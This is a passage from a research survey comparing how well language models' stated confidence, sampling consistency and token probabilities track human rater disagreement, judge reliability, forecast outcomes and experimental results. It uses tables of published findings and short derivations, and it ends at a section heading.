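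Part of the conflict between simulating and describing is mathematical. Suppose that 60% of a group answers "yes" and nothing distinguishes its members. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time. A model that predicts "yes" for a random 60% is right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, although its answers match the group's shares. A model that predicts each individual as accurately as possible should therefore produce too little variety, even if it can estimate the true shares correctly.

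Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found an extreme case of this collapse. They asked Llama 3.3 (70B) to choose one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis from a list of 300 US airports. At a temperature of 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 runs. At 1.0, it chose O'Hare in 97% of runs and Midway, Chicago's other large airport, in the rest. When they asked for a distribution instead, the model named 34 or 35 destinations.

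The paper concludes that repeated choices reveal the model's single best guess, while the verbalized distribution reflects the model's beliefs about all the options. The experiment had no data on real travellers, so it doesn't show which method was more accurate.

Their main experiments give a reason to be cautious about verbalized distributions. Repeated requests to one model soon produced the same leading destinations, but models of different sizes gave different ones. For 20 invented travellers, the most likely destinations from the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models matched only 30% of the time. In the other cases, at least one model's answer must have been wrong, however consistent its percentages were across requests.

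### What a match with a population shows

Suppose a model writes that 60% of labour economists and 30% of employers would say a four-day week raises output per worker, and surveys confirm both figures. The model has accurately estimated the opinions of the two groups. These figures cannot be its own confidence in the claim, because its confidence in a single claim cannot be both 60% and 30%. Meister and colleagues average their scores over groups that often disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, so a model scores well by changing its percentages to match each group.

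A percentage that matches the survey answers is still a probability. If 60% of economists say yes, there is a 60% chance that an economist picked at random will say yes. Percentages can be well calibrated in this sense and still be far from the survey answers on individual questions. Calibration pools many questions, so estimates that are too high on some can cancel out estimates that are too low on others. After the temperature adjustment, GPT-4's token probabilities had an expected calibration error of only 0.07 against the survey answers, but their average distance from those answers was 0.273.

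A model's match with survey responses doesn't depend on whether the majority is right. If 60% of a population believes a false claim, a model that gives the claim 60% gets a perfect score, while a model that gives it 1% is off by 0.59. The views of a well-informed group can be evidence about the truth, but surveying the group can't show how much weight those views deserve.

A poor match with survey responses also doesn't show that token probabilities misrepresent the model's own answers. GPT-4's token probabilities were a bad estimate of how Americans would respond, but they could still predict GPT-4's own choices well.

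## Judgement calls on which human raters split

For judgement calls, such as whether a comment is offensive or a student's answer deserves a mark, researchers usually have votes from several raters instead of an answer key. Most datasets keep only the majority label, which researchers then treat as the right answer. This lets them calculate an expected calibration error (ECE), but the result can be badly misleading when raters disagree.

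### An item on which raters divide 6 to 4

Suppose a dataset contains many comments that six out of ten raters call offensive, so the majority label for each is "offensive". The table shows scores for three invented models on such a dataset. The last column is the total variation distance between each model's probabilities and the raters' votes.

| Model's probability of "offensive" | Accuracy against the majority | ECE | Distance from the raters |
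|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

When raters split 60/40 and the majority label counts as correct, a model that always picks that label with 60% confidence has an ECE of 0.40, because its accuracy is 100%. A model that picks the same label with 100% confidence has an ECE of 0, even though four in ten raters disagree with it.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts the raters' distribution for every item. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't meet this requirement. An oracle that knows the distribution always predicts the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is below 100% whenever raters disagree, and ECE therefore counts it as miscalibrated.

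The majority label also depends on how many raters the researchers hired. If 60% of all potential raters would call a comment offensive, a panel of three has an "offensive" majority 65% of the time, a panel of five 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A model that always answers "offensive" would need a different confidence for each panel size to be well calibrated, even for the same comment.

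Calibration against the majority makes sense for predicting the decision of a fixed panel. If a platform removes comments by a vote of five moderators, 68% is the right confidence that they will remove this one. But the 68% doesn't measure how offensive the comment is or how many people object to it.

### Comparing with the whole split

Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model with the full distribution of votes on each item, using three measures. The first is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The second is the model's entropy minus the raters' entropy, which shows whether the model is as uncertain as the raters. The third is how often the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the raters. Entropy alone is not enough, since the 40% model in the table has the same entropy as the raters but gives more probability to the wrong label.

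The researchers tested the measures on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model the researchers fine-tuned for the task.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Average distance from the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
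| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, temperature adjusted | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

Baan and colleagues found that the oracle had the worst expected calibration error (ECE) of the three. Adjusting the temperature removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but hardly brought its predictions closer to the raters' judgements. The adjustment led to fewer very large errors, but also to fewer predictions that were almost exactly right.

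Distance from the raters can reward overconfidence, as ECE does, when each item has few votes. Suppose each item has a single vote, from a population that divides 60/40. A model that predicts 60/40 has an expected distance of 0.48 from that vote, while a model that predicts 100/0 has an expected distance of 0.40. Squaring the distance avoids this problem, because the expected squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the true share. Baan and colleagues had 100 votes per item, but most datasets have between three and five.

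### Medicine and grading with a single answer key

Studies of treatment choice and grading often score confidence against one accepted answer. A clinical study compared all three types of confidence on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using patient scenarios from licensing exams, published case reports and hospital practice. The models answered in free text, and two physicians graded each answer without seeing each other's grades. They accepted any answer that was as correct and specific as the reference answer.

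Sampling consistency was best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.79 when the researchers measured agreement among 15 answers by comparing sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). But these similarity scores clustered between 0.8 and 1.0, so they were poorly calibrated. When GPT-4 counted the matching answers instead, the AUROC was slightly lower (0.66 to 0.74) but calibration was better. Stated confidence was consistently too high.

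Nearly all the measures worked better for diagnosis than for choosing a treatment. GPT-4's best sampling score was 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment, and Llama 2's was 0.77 on diagnosis and 0.56 on treatment. Llama 3 was an exception, with 0.68 on diagnosis and 0.75 on treatment. A likely reason for the general pattern, which the study did not test, is that a patient usually has one main diagnosis but may have several acceptable treatments.

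All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Token probability discriminated better than stated confidence in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but worse in their successors, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The results are therefore weak evidence about which signal a doctor should rely on with a current model.

*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on marking students' short answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. The model agreed with the human label 70.4% of the time. The researchers asked the model for a probability, read the token probability of its label without any reasoning, and measured how often samples at five temperatures gave the same label. They also trained a classifier to combine these three signals with the length of the student's answer. The table includes the largest gap between confidence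 and accuracy in any confidence bin.

| Confidence score | Brier score | ECE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Sampled | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Combined | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Combined, with ambiguity estimate | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Sampling did best of the three single signals on Brier score and ECE, but it had the largest error in any single bin. Token probability was the worst at separating right grades from wrong ones. The researchers computed all these figures after recalibrating each score on a tenth of the data, so the figures don't show how accurate the raw scores were.

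Cong and colleagues estimated ambiguity by grouping student answers with similar meanings and measuring how mixed the human labels were within each group. Including this estimate made the biggest difference. A teacher who reviewed the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence could then leave the rest to the model at about 90% accuracy.

This estimate probably doesn't measure disagreement between graders, because the dataset has only one label per answer and answers were grouped without regard to the question. "It gets hotter" could be right for one question and wrong for another, so a group containing both cases would have mixed labels even if all graders agreed.

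### Verbalized and sampled estimates of rater disagreement

Several newer studies compare models' confidence with how raters voted. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) used posts that raters had judged for hate speech or emotion, and pairs of chatbot replies that raters had compared for helpfulness. The models either estimated in writing the percentage of raters who would choose a label or predicted the most likely label ten times.

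The researchers measured the distance between predicted and actual shares. They also calculated the variance $p(1-p)$ for each item, where $p$ is the share choosing a label, and correlated the models' variances with the raters'. The variance is 0.24 for a 6 to 4 split and zero for a unanimous vote. Across 120 settings, the written percentages gave the higher correlation in 95% and the smaller distance in 92.5%, but they predicted the majority label better in only 28.3%.

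The two prompts called for different answers, however. A model that correctly predicted a 6-to-4 split among raters should write 60%, but should name the majority label all ten times when asked for the most likely label. The result is a good reason not to read agreement between such samples as agreement between people, but it isn't a fair test of how well a sampled model can predict the split.

Even the percentages the models wrote were only loosely related to how much the raters disagreed. Without worked examples in the prompt, their average correlation with the variance in the raters' judgements ranged from about 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human votes did better on most of the datasets.

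### Whether reasoning helps

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models to models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They tested the chat models both with and without a request to reason briefly. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual vote shares on items where the minority had between a third and half of the votes. The prompts contained no worked examples.

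| Task | Chat models, no reasoning | Chat models, brief reasoning | Models trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful reply | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Brief reasoning helped chat models on every task. Models trained to reason did worse than chat models that reasoned briefly, and Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of training significantly harms predictions when raters disagree strongly. Their results support a weaker conclusion, since the models trained to reason beat chat models that didn't reason on four of the five tasks. When the prompt included worked examples, the models trained to reason did worse on average than chat models that didn't reason. Making the trained models reason for longer rarely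 helped.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two DeepSeek models, a chat model and a reasoning model, made different predictions. In 85% of the cases, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. Training on problems with one right answer could plausibly encourage the reasoning model's assumption.

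All the averages in the table are worse than the result of always guessing 50%. That guess gives a distance of at most 0.167, because the items have shares between one third and two thirds. It couldn't identify disputed items in a mixed set, but the comparison shows that the models underestimated disagreement or chose the wrong majority on many of these items.

### Stated confidence on sarcasm and offensiveness

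A model's stated confidence could also reflect disagreement among raters, even when the model isn't asked to predict their votes. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked two models with 8 billion parameters for a label, a rationale that considered possible disagreement, and a confidence above 50%. They treated "sarcastic, 80%" as an 80/20 distribution and compared it with the votes of three to six raters.

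The table adds the approximate score for always answering 50/50, which is the raters' average agreement minus one half.

| Task | Average rater agreement | Always 50/50 | Qwen3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 76% | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Positive or negative emotion | 75% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Offensiveness | 83% | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

On sarcasm, both models were much further from the raters than a 50/50 guess. They chose the majority label only about half the time, so much of the distance came from confidently choosing the minority label. On emotion, they were only slightly closer to the raters than the guess.

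Correlations between the models' and raters' distributions looked better, at 0.20 to 0.34 for sarcasm, 0.50 to 0.58 for offensiveness and 0.60 to 0.66 for emotion. But Lu and colleagues correlated the probabilities of particular labels, so a model could score well by choosing the right side without identifying which items were disputed. Adding two labelled examples to the prompt raised accuracy but increased the average distance from 0.31 to 0.32 for both models. Training models on the raters' votes reduced the distance substantially.

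### Sampled and token-based uncertainty

Sampling a model's ordinary labels, without asking it about other people, gives a similarly weak signal. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models label each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The entropy of the models' labels correlated only weakly (0.20 to 0.24) with the entropy of the raters' labels, for models as different as GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 (8B). Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-mini.

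With only three to five raters per comment, chance alone would keep these correlations well below 1, but it can't fully explain the low figures, because a small classifier trained on the same kind of data reached 0.471. Inoshita and colleagues found that the models followed the raters best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worst on emotions that depend on context, such as approval and realisation. The distance between models and raters also grew as raters disagreed more.

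How closely token probabilities track human disagreement depends on why people differ. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested 30 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. On general-knowledge questions, the models' uncertainty correlated weakly to moderately with the spread of human answers. On preference questions, such as naming something that protects you from the sun at the beach, the correlation was consistent but very weak. People and models may find the same facts obscure, which would produce a correlation on knowledge questions even if the models were not sensitive to differences of opinion.

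Instruction tuning weakened the link between human and model uncertainty, but the models' internal activations still contained some information about human uncertainty. For Gemma 2 (9B), the output of a predictor trained on these activations correlated at about 0.6 with the spread of human answers on the knowledge questions, compared with at most 0.32 for measures based on the model's token probabilities.

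Models are sometimes less decisive than people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three annotators and several models could choose either side of a question or answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model declined to take a side when an annotator took one. Having an explicit option to express doubt may have contributed to this. The number of answers classed as overconfident also depends on the annotators, because a model's answer can only be classed that way when an annotator chose "Unknown".

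### Language models as judges

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models as judges to score other models' replies in place of human raters. A judge's uncertainty matters because they can use it to decide which cases to send to a person.

Reasoning before the verdict can hide that uncertainty. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score chatbot replies from 1 to 9 and used the token probabilities of all nine scores. They tested this on MT-Bench, a set of replies that people had compared in pairs, measuring accuracy on pairs with unanimous votes and squared error against the average vote on all pairs.

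| Judge | Spread of its scores | Accuracy, unanimous pairs | Squared error, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 0.116 | 83.2% | 0.097 |
| GPT-4o, brief reasoning | 0.041 | 83.6% | 0.115 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), no reasoning | 0.093 | 81.5% | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), brief reasoning | 0.068 | 78.7% | 0.129 |

For GPT-4o, reasoning hardly changed accuracy on the clear cases but worsened the match with the average vote. This seems to conflict with Ni and colleagues' finding that brief reasoning helps. A likely reason is that their models wrote down estimates of the share of raters choosing each answer, which can still reflect the arguments on both sides.

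*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the same problem with judges that reasoned in prose and could then return the verdict "conflicting". A judge that gave "conflicting" a low probability might still have considered it.

Asking a model to state a probability can work better than using its token probabilities. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an LLM judge compared 490 pairs of answers. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed win rates by 0.12 on average, and its token probabilities by 0.27, with each confidence bin weighted equally. The stated probabilities were still unreliable in places, since answers that the judge gave a 60% to 80% chance of winning won 46% of the time.

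Repeated verdicts from one judge are a poor guide to whether other judges would agree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at temperature 1, but with each other 76% of the time.

A model can also state high confidence in both clear and disputed cases. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judged which of two stories was more like a third, and rated its confidence 5, the maximum, on most items. On those items, it agreed with confident human annotators about 95% to 97% of the time, but with unconfident ones only about two-thirds of the time.

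Judges agree with people somewhat more when people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a judge making yes-or-no decisions matched the most common human label 75.5% of the time when two of five raters had chosen it, and 80% of the time when three or four had. The difference is too small to identify disputed items well from the judge's errors.

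### Deciding where more human votes would help

A judge may predict a 60/40 split because the raters are divided or because the judge lacks information about their views, so more human votes may or may not be useful. Lail (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge.

The judge's stated confidence was no guide to its accuracy. When it predicted the rolls of three-sided dice from written descriptions, its error was almost the same with no information about a die as with a vague hint that the die was weighted, but its average confidence was 91 out of 100 without information and 0.4 with the hint. On ChaosNLI, its average confidence was above 90, yet its predicted vote distributions differed from the real ones by about 0.24 in total variation distance, roughly the same error as the much older RoBERTa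 classifier.

Lail's method treats the judge's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human votes. If the judge predicts a share $\hat q$ for a label, its prediction is worth $\lambda$ votes, and $c$ of $n$ real raters choose that label, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda \hat q + c}{\lambda + n}.$$

On ChaosNLI, each prediction counted as much as about five human votes. With the same weight, if the judge predicts 90% "offensive" and six of ten raters then choose "offensive", the estimate would be (4.5 + 6)/15 = 70%. The prediction's weight plus the number of votes, $\lambda + n$, measures how much evidence supports the estimate. A 60% estimate has the same entropy whether it is based on a hundred votes or only on the judge's prediction, but new votes are far more likely to change it if it is based only on the prediction.

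Lail simulated sending a tenth of the ChaosNLI items to human raters. Choosing the items on which the judge's ignorance seemed greatest removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing the items with the highest entropy. Choosing the items with the fewest existing votes removed 14.3, about as much as Lail's method. That method could do better only if the judge's ignorance varied widely between items, and on ChaosNLI it was about the same for all of them.

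## Forecasts and open research questions

Human votes can serve as the reference answer for whether a comment is offensive, but not for whether a drug trial will succeed, which has one right answer that nobody knows yet. Forecasts are the best test of a model's confidence on such questions, because the outcome becomes known later and the model can't have learned it in training. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) built a calibration test from questions on the prediction market Kalshi whose outcomes all came after the models' training.

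### Three numbers for one forecast

If someone asks a model whether a planned trial of a four-day week will find higher output per worker and the model writes "60%", that number is its stated probability of an event.

In ten more runs, the model might give probabilities anywhere from 50% to 70%. This spread shows how noisy its forecast is, but not how likely the event is.

The model's confidence in its own forecast is also different from the probability it forecasts. A model should give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be entirely sure of that figure. It might also give a candidate in an obscure local election a 50% chance of winning because it knows nothing about either candidate.

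Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, represent this difference with a Beta distribution, a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean $m$ is the forecast, and its variance measures uncertainty about the forecast:

$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

The forecast is 60% both with $\alpha=30$ and $\beta=20$ and with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, but the standard deviation is 7 points in the first case and 20 in the second. The sum $\alpha+\beta$ works much like the number of votes in Lail's method for raters.

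These two curves both give "yes" a 60% chance, so they earn the same score whatever happens, and a single outcome can't show which is better. Dai and colleagues therefore also used human forecasts, assuming that people's forecasts cluster more tightly when an event's probability is clearer.

### Stated, averaged and token-probability forecasts

Dai and colleagues collected 11,355 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, mostly about politics and economics. They tested seven models on the 1,614 questions settled between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training had ended.

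Each model stated a probability once at temperature 0. The researchers also averaged the stated probabilities from repeated runs, three for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten for the others. They had each of the six open models write a rationale and then answer "Yes" or "No", and divided the token probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of both words.

The table gives the Brier score for five of the models, with the AUROC in brackets. The last column gives the results for the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a separate billion-parameter model that takes the question and the stated forecast as input and outputs a mixture of Beta distributions.

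| Model | Stated once | Average of repeated forecasts | Token probability | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 (0.723) | 0.143 (0.736) | – | 0.125 (0.742) |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.157 (0.655) | 0.151 (0.669) | 0.265 (0.656) | 0.135 (0.679) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 (0.661) | 0.143 (0.700) | 0.232 (0.664) | 0.133 (0.686) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.174 (0.655) | 0.165 (0.676) | 0.261 (0.633) | 0.133 (0.683) |
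| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 (0.633) | 0.169 (0.661) | 0.222 (0.619) | 0.137 (0.673) |

The answer was "no" for 83% of the questions, so a forecaster who always said 17% would have had a Brier score of about 0.141. No model's single stated forecasts scored that well, and the best averages only roughly matched it. The AUROCs show that the forecasts contained information about which events were more likely, but the probabilities were too extreme for that information to produce a better Brier score than the constant forecast.

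Token probability ranked events about as well as stated probability did in the larger models, but its Brier scores were far worse. A forecaster who always says 0% or 100% has a Brier score equal to the share of wrong answers. For Llama 3.3, that share was 0.274 and the Brier score was 0.265, so nearly all the token probabilities must have been close to 0 or 1. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the rationale, which fits the earlier findings on reasoning. The result is therefore not evidence about token probabilities read without a rationale.

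Averaging improved both the Brier score and the AUROC for all seven models. The gain in Brier score has a simple explanation. If $p_k$ is the forecast from run $k$, $\bar p$ is the average and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-y)^2 = (\bar p-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The average forecast beats a typical single forecast by exactly the variance between runs. Averaging improved Qwen3-32B's score by 0.015, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 points if its forecast at temperature 0 was as good as a typical sampled one. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by only 0.003, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points under the same assumption.

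In this experiment, the researchers averaged the percentages the model stated. They did not count how often it answered "yes", so the experiment does not include sampling consistency in the usual sense. A model that writes 60% in every run might still answer "yes" every time.

The average human forecast had a Brier score of 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.958, far better than any model's. But people could follow the news while the questions were open, so the comparison doesn't show that they would do better than the models given the same information.

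### Which number warns of a bad forecast

Dai and colleagues ranked forecasts by three measures of confidence and checked whether the Brier score, which is higher for worse forecasts, rose as confidence fell. The confidence that models stated after giving their forecast predicted error noisily. The variance between runs predicted it better, but distinguished poorly among the most uncertain forecasts. The variance from the calibrator rose consistently with error.

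Part of the calibrator's success may come from the formula for the variance of a Beta distribution, which contains the factor $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the mean. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of $m$ has an expected Brier score of $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. So if the calibrator gave every question the same $\alpha+\beta$, its variance would still rise with the Brier score, although the variance would add no information to the forecast. A stricter test would compare forecasts with the same mean and different variances.

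The meaning of the variance also depends on the source of the human forecasts. Metaculus supplies the distribution of individual people's forecasts, so for its questions the calibrator learned from disagreement between people. Polymarket supplies only prices, so the researchers used the spread of the price over time, which reflects changes of opinion. The calibrator has no access to the original model's internal state, so its variance does not measure that model's own confidence.

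Much of the improvement in the forecasts themselves did not require a Beta distribution. Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one curve to all of a model's forecasts, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.125. But on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251, while the calibrator improved it to 0.228. A correction learned from one set of questions can be wrong for another, which is a serious problem for open questions that resemble none of the settled ones.

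### How wording moves a stated probability

A prompt can push a model's forecasts further from 50% without making them more accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that were settled that December, and found that none significantly improved accuracy. With a plain request, forecasts were 13.4 points from 50% on average. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the model updates a starting probability on each piece of evidence, raised this distance to 19.9 points and worsened the Brier score by 0.030. A warning against overconfidence left the distance almost unchanged at 13.7 points.

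How a prompt attributes new information also matters. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this with everyday inferences from image captions. A model gave the probability of a statement about a scene, then gave it again in a separate call that included a new sentence, which human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. The prompt presented the new sentence either as something "you learned" or with the words "Someone said that".

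All 15 model set-ups moved in the annotated direction on average, by 16 to 29 points when the prompt presented the new sentence as fact. Attributing the sentence to "someone" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of them. A smaller reaction to hearsay is reasonable, but the models also moved in the wrong direction more often. In one case, the new sentence claimed that two college football players were 10 years old. Gemma 4 (26B)'s probability for the statement fell from 80% to 0% when the claim was presented as fact, but rose to 100% when the claim was attributed to "someone", apparently because the model rejected it as incompatible with the scene.

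The format of the request had a larger effect on small models. When Jhang asked OLMo 2 (7B) for five probabilities with weights and took the weighted average, the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) fell from 42% to 5%. But the model's average reaction to new evidence also fell, from 20.0 points to 6.3. The reaction fell by only 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and did not fall for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Less extreme numbers are not necessarily better, since a model could produce them by responding less to the evidence.

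The five estimates also let us compare the doubt a model states with how much its answers vary between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates within one response had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. When Jhang asked it for a single probability twice, the two answers differed by 2.3 points on average, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 2 points. A model can therefore give nearly the same number every time and still report a much wider range of plausible values.

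These scenes have no true probabilities, so the experiment can't show which format produced the better numbers.

### Predicting research results

Many research questions will also have a known answer once somebody runs the experiment. BrainBench (Luo and colleagues, 2024), an early test based on token probabilities, showed a model two versions of a neuroscience abstract with different results. It took the version with the lower perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean token probability) as the model's prediction, and the size of the difference in perplexity as the model's confidence.

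Later work has mostly relied on stated confidence. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) drew 405 questions about experimental outcomes from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. The 15 models tested were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

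The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility ratings they gave. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. Models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible, so the questions did differ in how predictable they were for models, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this. Giving the models relevant background facts raised their accuracy by about 3 points and left their stated confidence roughly the same.

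Agreement between answers looks more promising in a study of machine-learning research. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked models which of two ideas had scored better on a benchmark, then asked again with the ideas in the opposite order. GPT-5 chose the same idea both times for 89% of pairs and was right on 69% of those. On the other pairs, one of its two answers had to be right and the other wrong, so its accuracy was 50%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had not been trained for this task chose consistently for only 29% of pairs, but was also right on 69% of those, so even the weaker model was more accurate when its answers agreed.

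Training the same Qwen3 on thousands of past results raised the share of pairs on which it was both consistent and right to 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5. On newer benchmarks from outside language processing, however, both models scored 46%. Some of the drop may come from closer contests in the second set, but it is still a reason not to assume that accuracy or calibration in one field will carry over to another.

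Models do worse when they have to judge whether an advance will happen at all. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used questions built from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions described a real advance and others an altered version of it. Six models were right 45% to 53% of the time on advances that appeared after their training, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.4 did barely better on advances from before its training ended, so the difficulty does not come only from predicting the future.

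A calibrated model that gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right must state 50% confidence on every one. It never gives its chosen answer less than 50%, because the other answer would then be more likely, and its average confidence must equal its accuracy. Wu and colleagues instead report substantial overconfidence. When GPT-5.4 had to choose which of four technical approaches would make an advance possible, it was right 79% of the time. It should therefore be fairly confident about how a result might come about, but only about 50% confident in its answer about whether it will.

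All six models also predicted that advances would appear later than they did, by 5 to 36 months on average. Part of this error arises because the test includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. If an advance is equally likely to appear in 2025 or 2029, a sensible average forecast is 2027. But the test includes the advance only if it appears in 2025, so the forecast always looks two years late.

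### Why matching samples are weak evidence

Suppose a model answers "true" in all 101 samples about an unproved conjecture. The same agreement among 101 people who had worked on the problem separately would be impressive. If each person had a 60% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for a panel of raters.

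Samples from one model differ from the answers of independent people because they all depend on the same training. If a model always gets 60% of open questions right and always gets the rest wrong, each sample is as accurate as a person who is right 60% of the time. But the majority of 101 samples is also right only 60% of the time, and the samples agree perfectly whether they are right or wrong.

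Real models fall between these extremes. If the errors of any two samples have a correlation of $\rho$ across questions, then $K$ samples are worth only

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when we average them. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred samples are worth about two. Further sampling measures the model's tendency to say "true" more precisely, but can't correct a mistake that all the samples share.

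Researchers can check answers to trivia questions against an answer key, which confirms that agreement among a model's sampled answers is a useful sign of correctness, but they can't yet do this for open questions. The training text may also repeat the field's prevailing guess many times, so a model could give that guess consistently without further evidence for it.

Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. On a few of Jhang's items, 12 or 13 of the 15 set-ups moved in the opposite direction to the human annotation. The annotation could be wrong, or the models could share a mistake, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

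### The comparison still to be made

None of these studies measures verbalized confidence, sampling consistency and token probability together on open research questions. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) covers both stated and token probabilities for research quality scores, but no later event will settle whether such a score was right.

A suitable study would start with several hundred experiments whose results are due within a year or two, such as registered clinical trials and planned replications. For each experiment, researchers would ask the same model for the probability of a positive result, collect its "yes" or "no" answers from perhaps 50 separate runs with reasoning, and record the token probabilities of both words without reasoning. They would separately ask how confident the model was in its stated probability.

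Each question should appear in a positive and a negated form ("Will the trial fail?"), so that a habit of answering "yes" isn't mistaken for confidence. Similarly, Mule and colleagues average a model's probabilities over both orders of the two ideas. Researchers should also record the text before each answer, since Kim and Kang found that it can determine which signal looks better. Comparison with a matched set of experiments completed before the model's training ended would show whether the signals diverge more when the answer is unknown.

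Once the results arrived, the researchers could compare each signal with the outcomes and with a forecast that always stated the average success rate. This would need many questions, because even among 100 experiments with a forecast of 70%, the observed success rate would have a standard error of nearly 5 points from chance alone.

Even then, the results would apply most directly to questions that someone already knows how to answer with an experiment. A conjecture that has remained unproven for decades may differ from those questions in ways that make a model's confidence misleading.

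## Methods that bring the signals together

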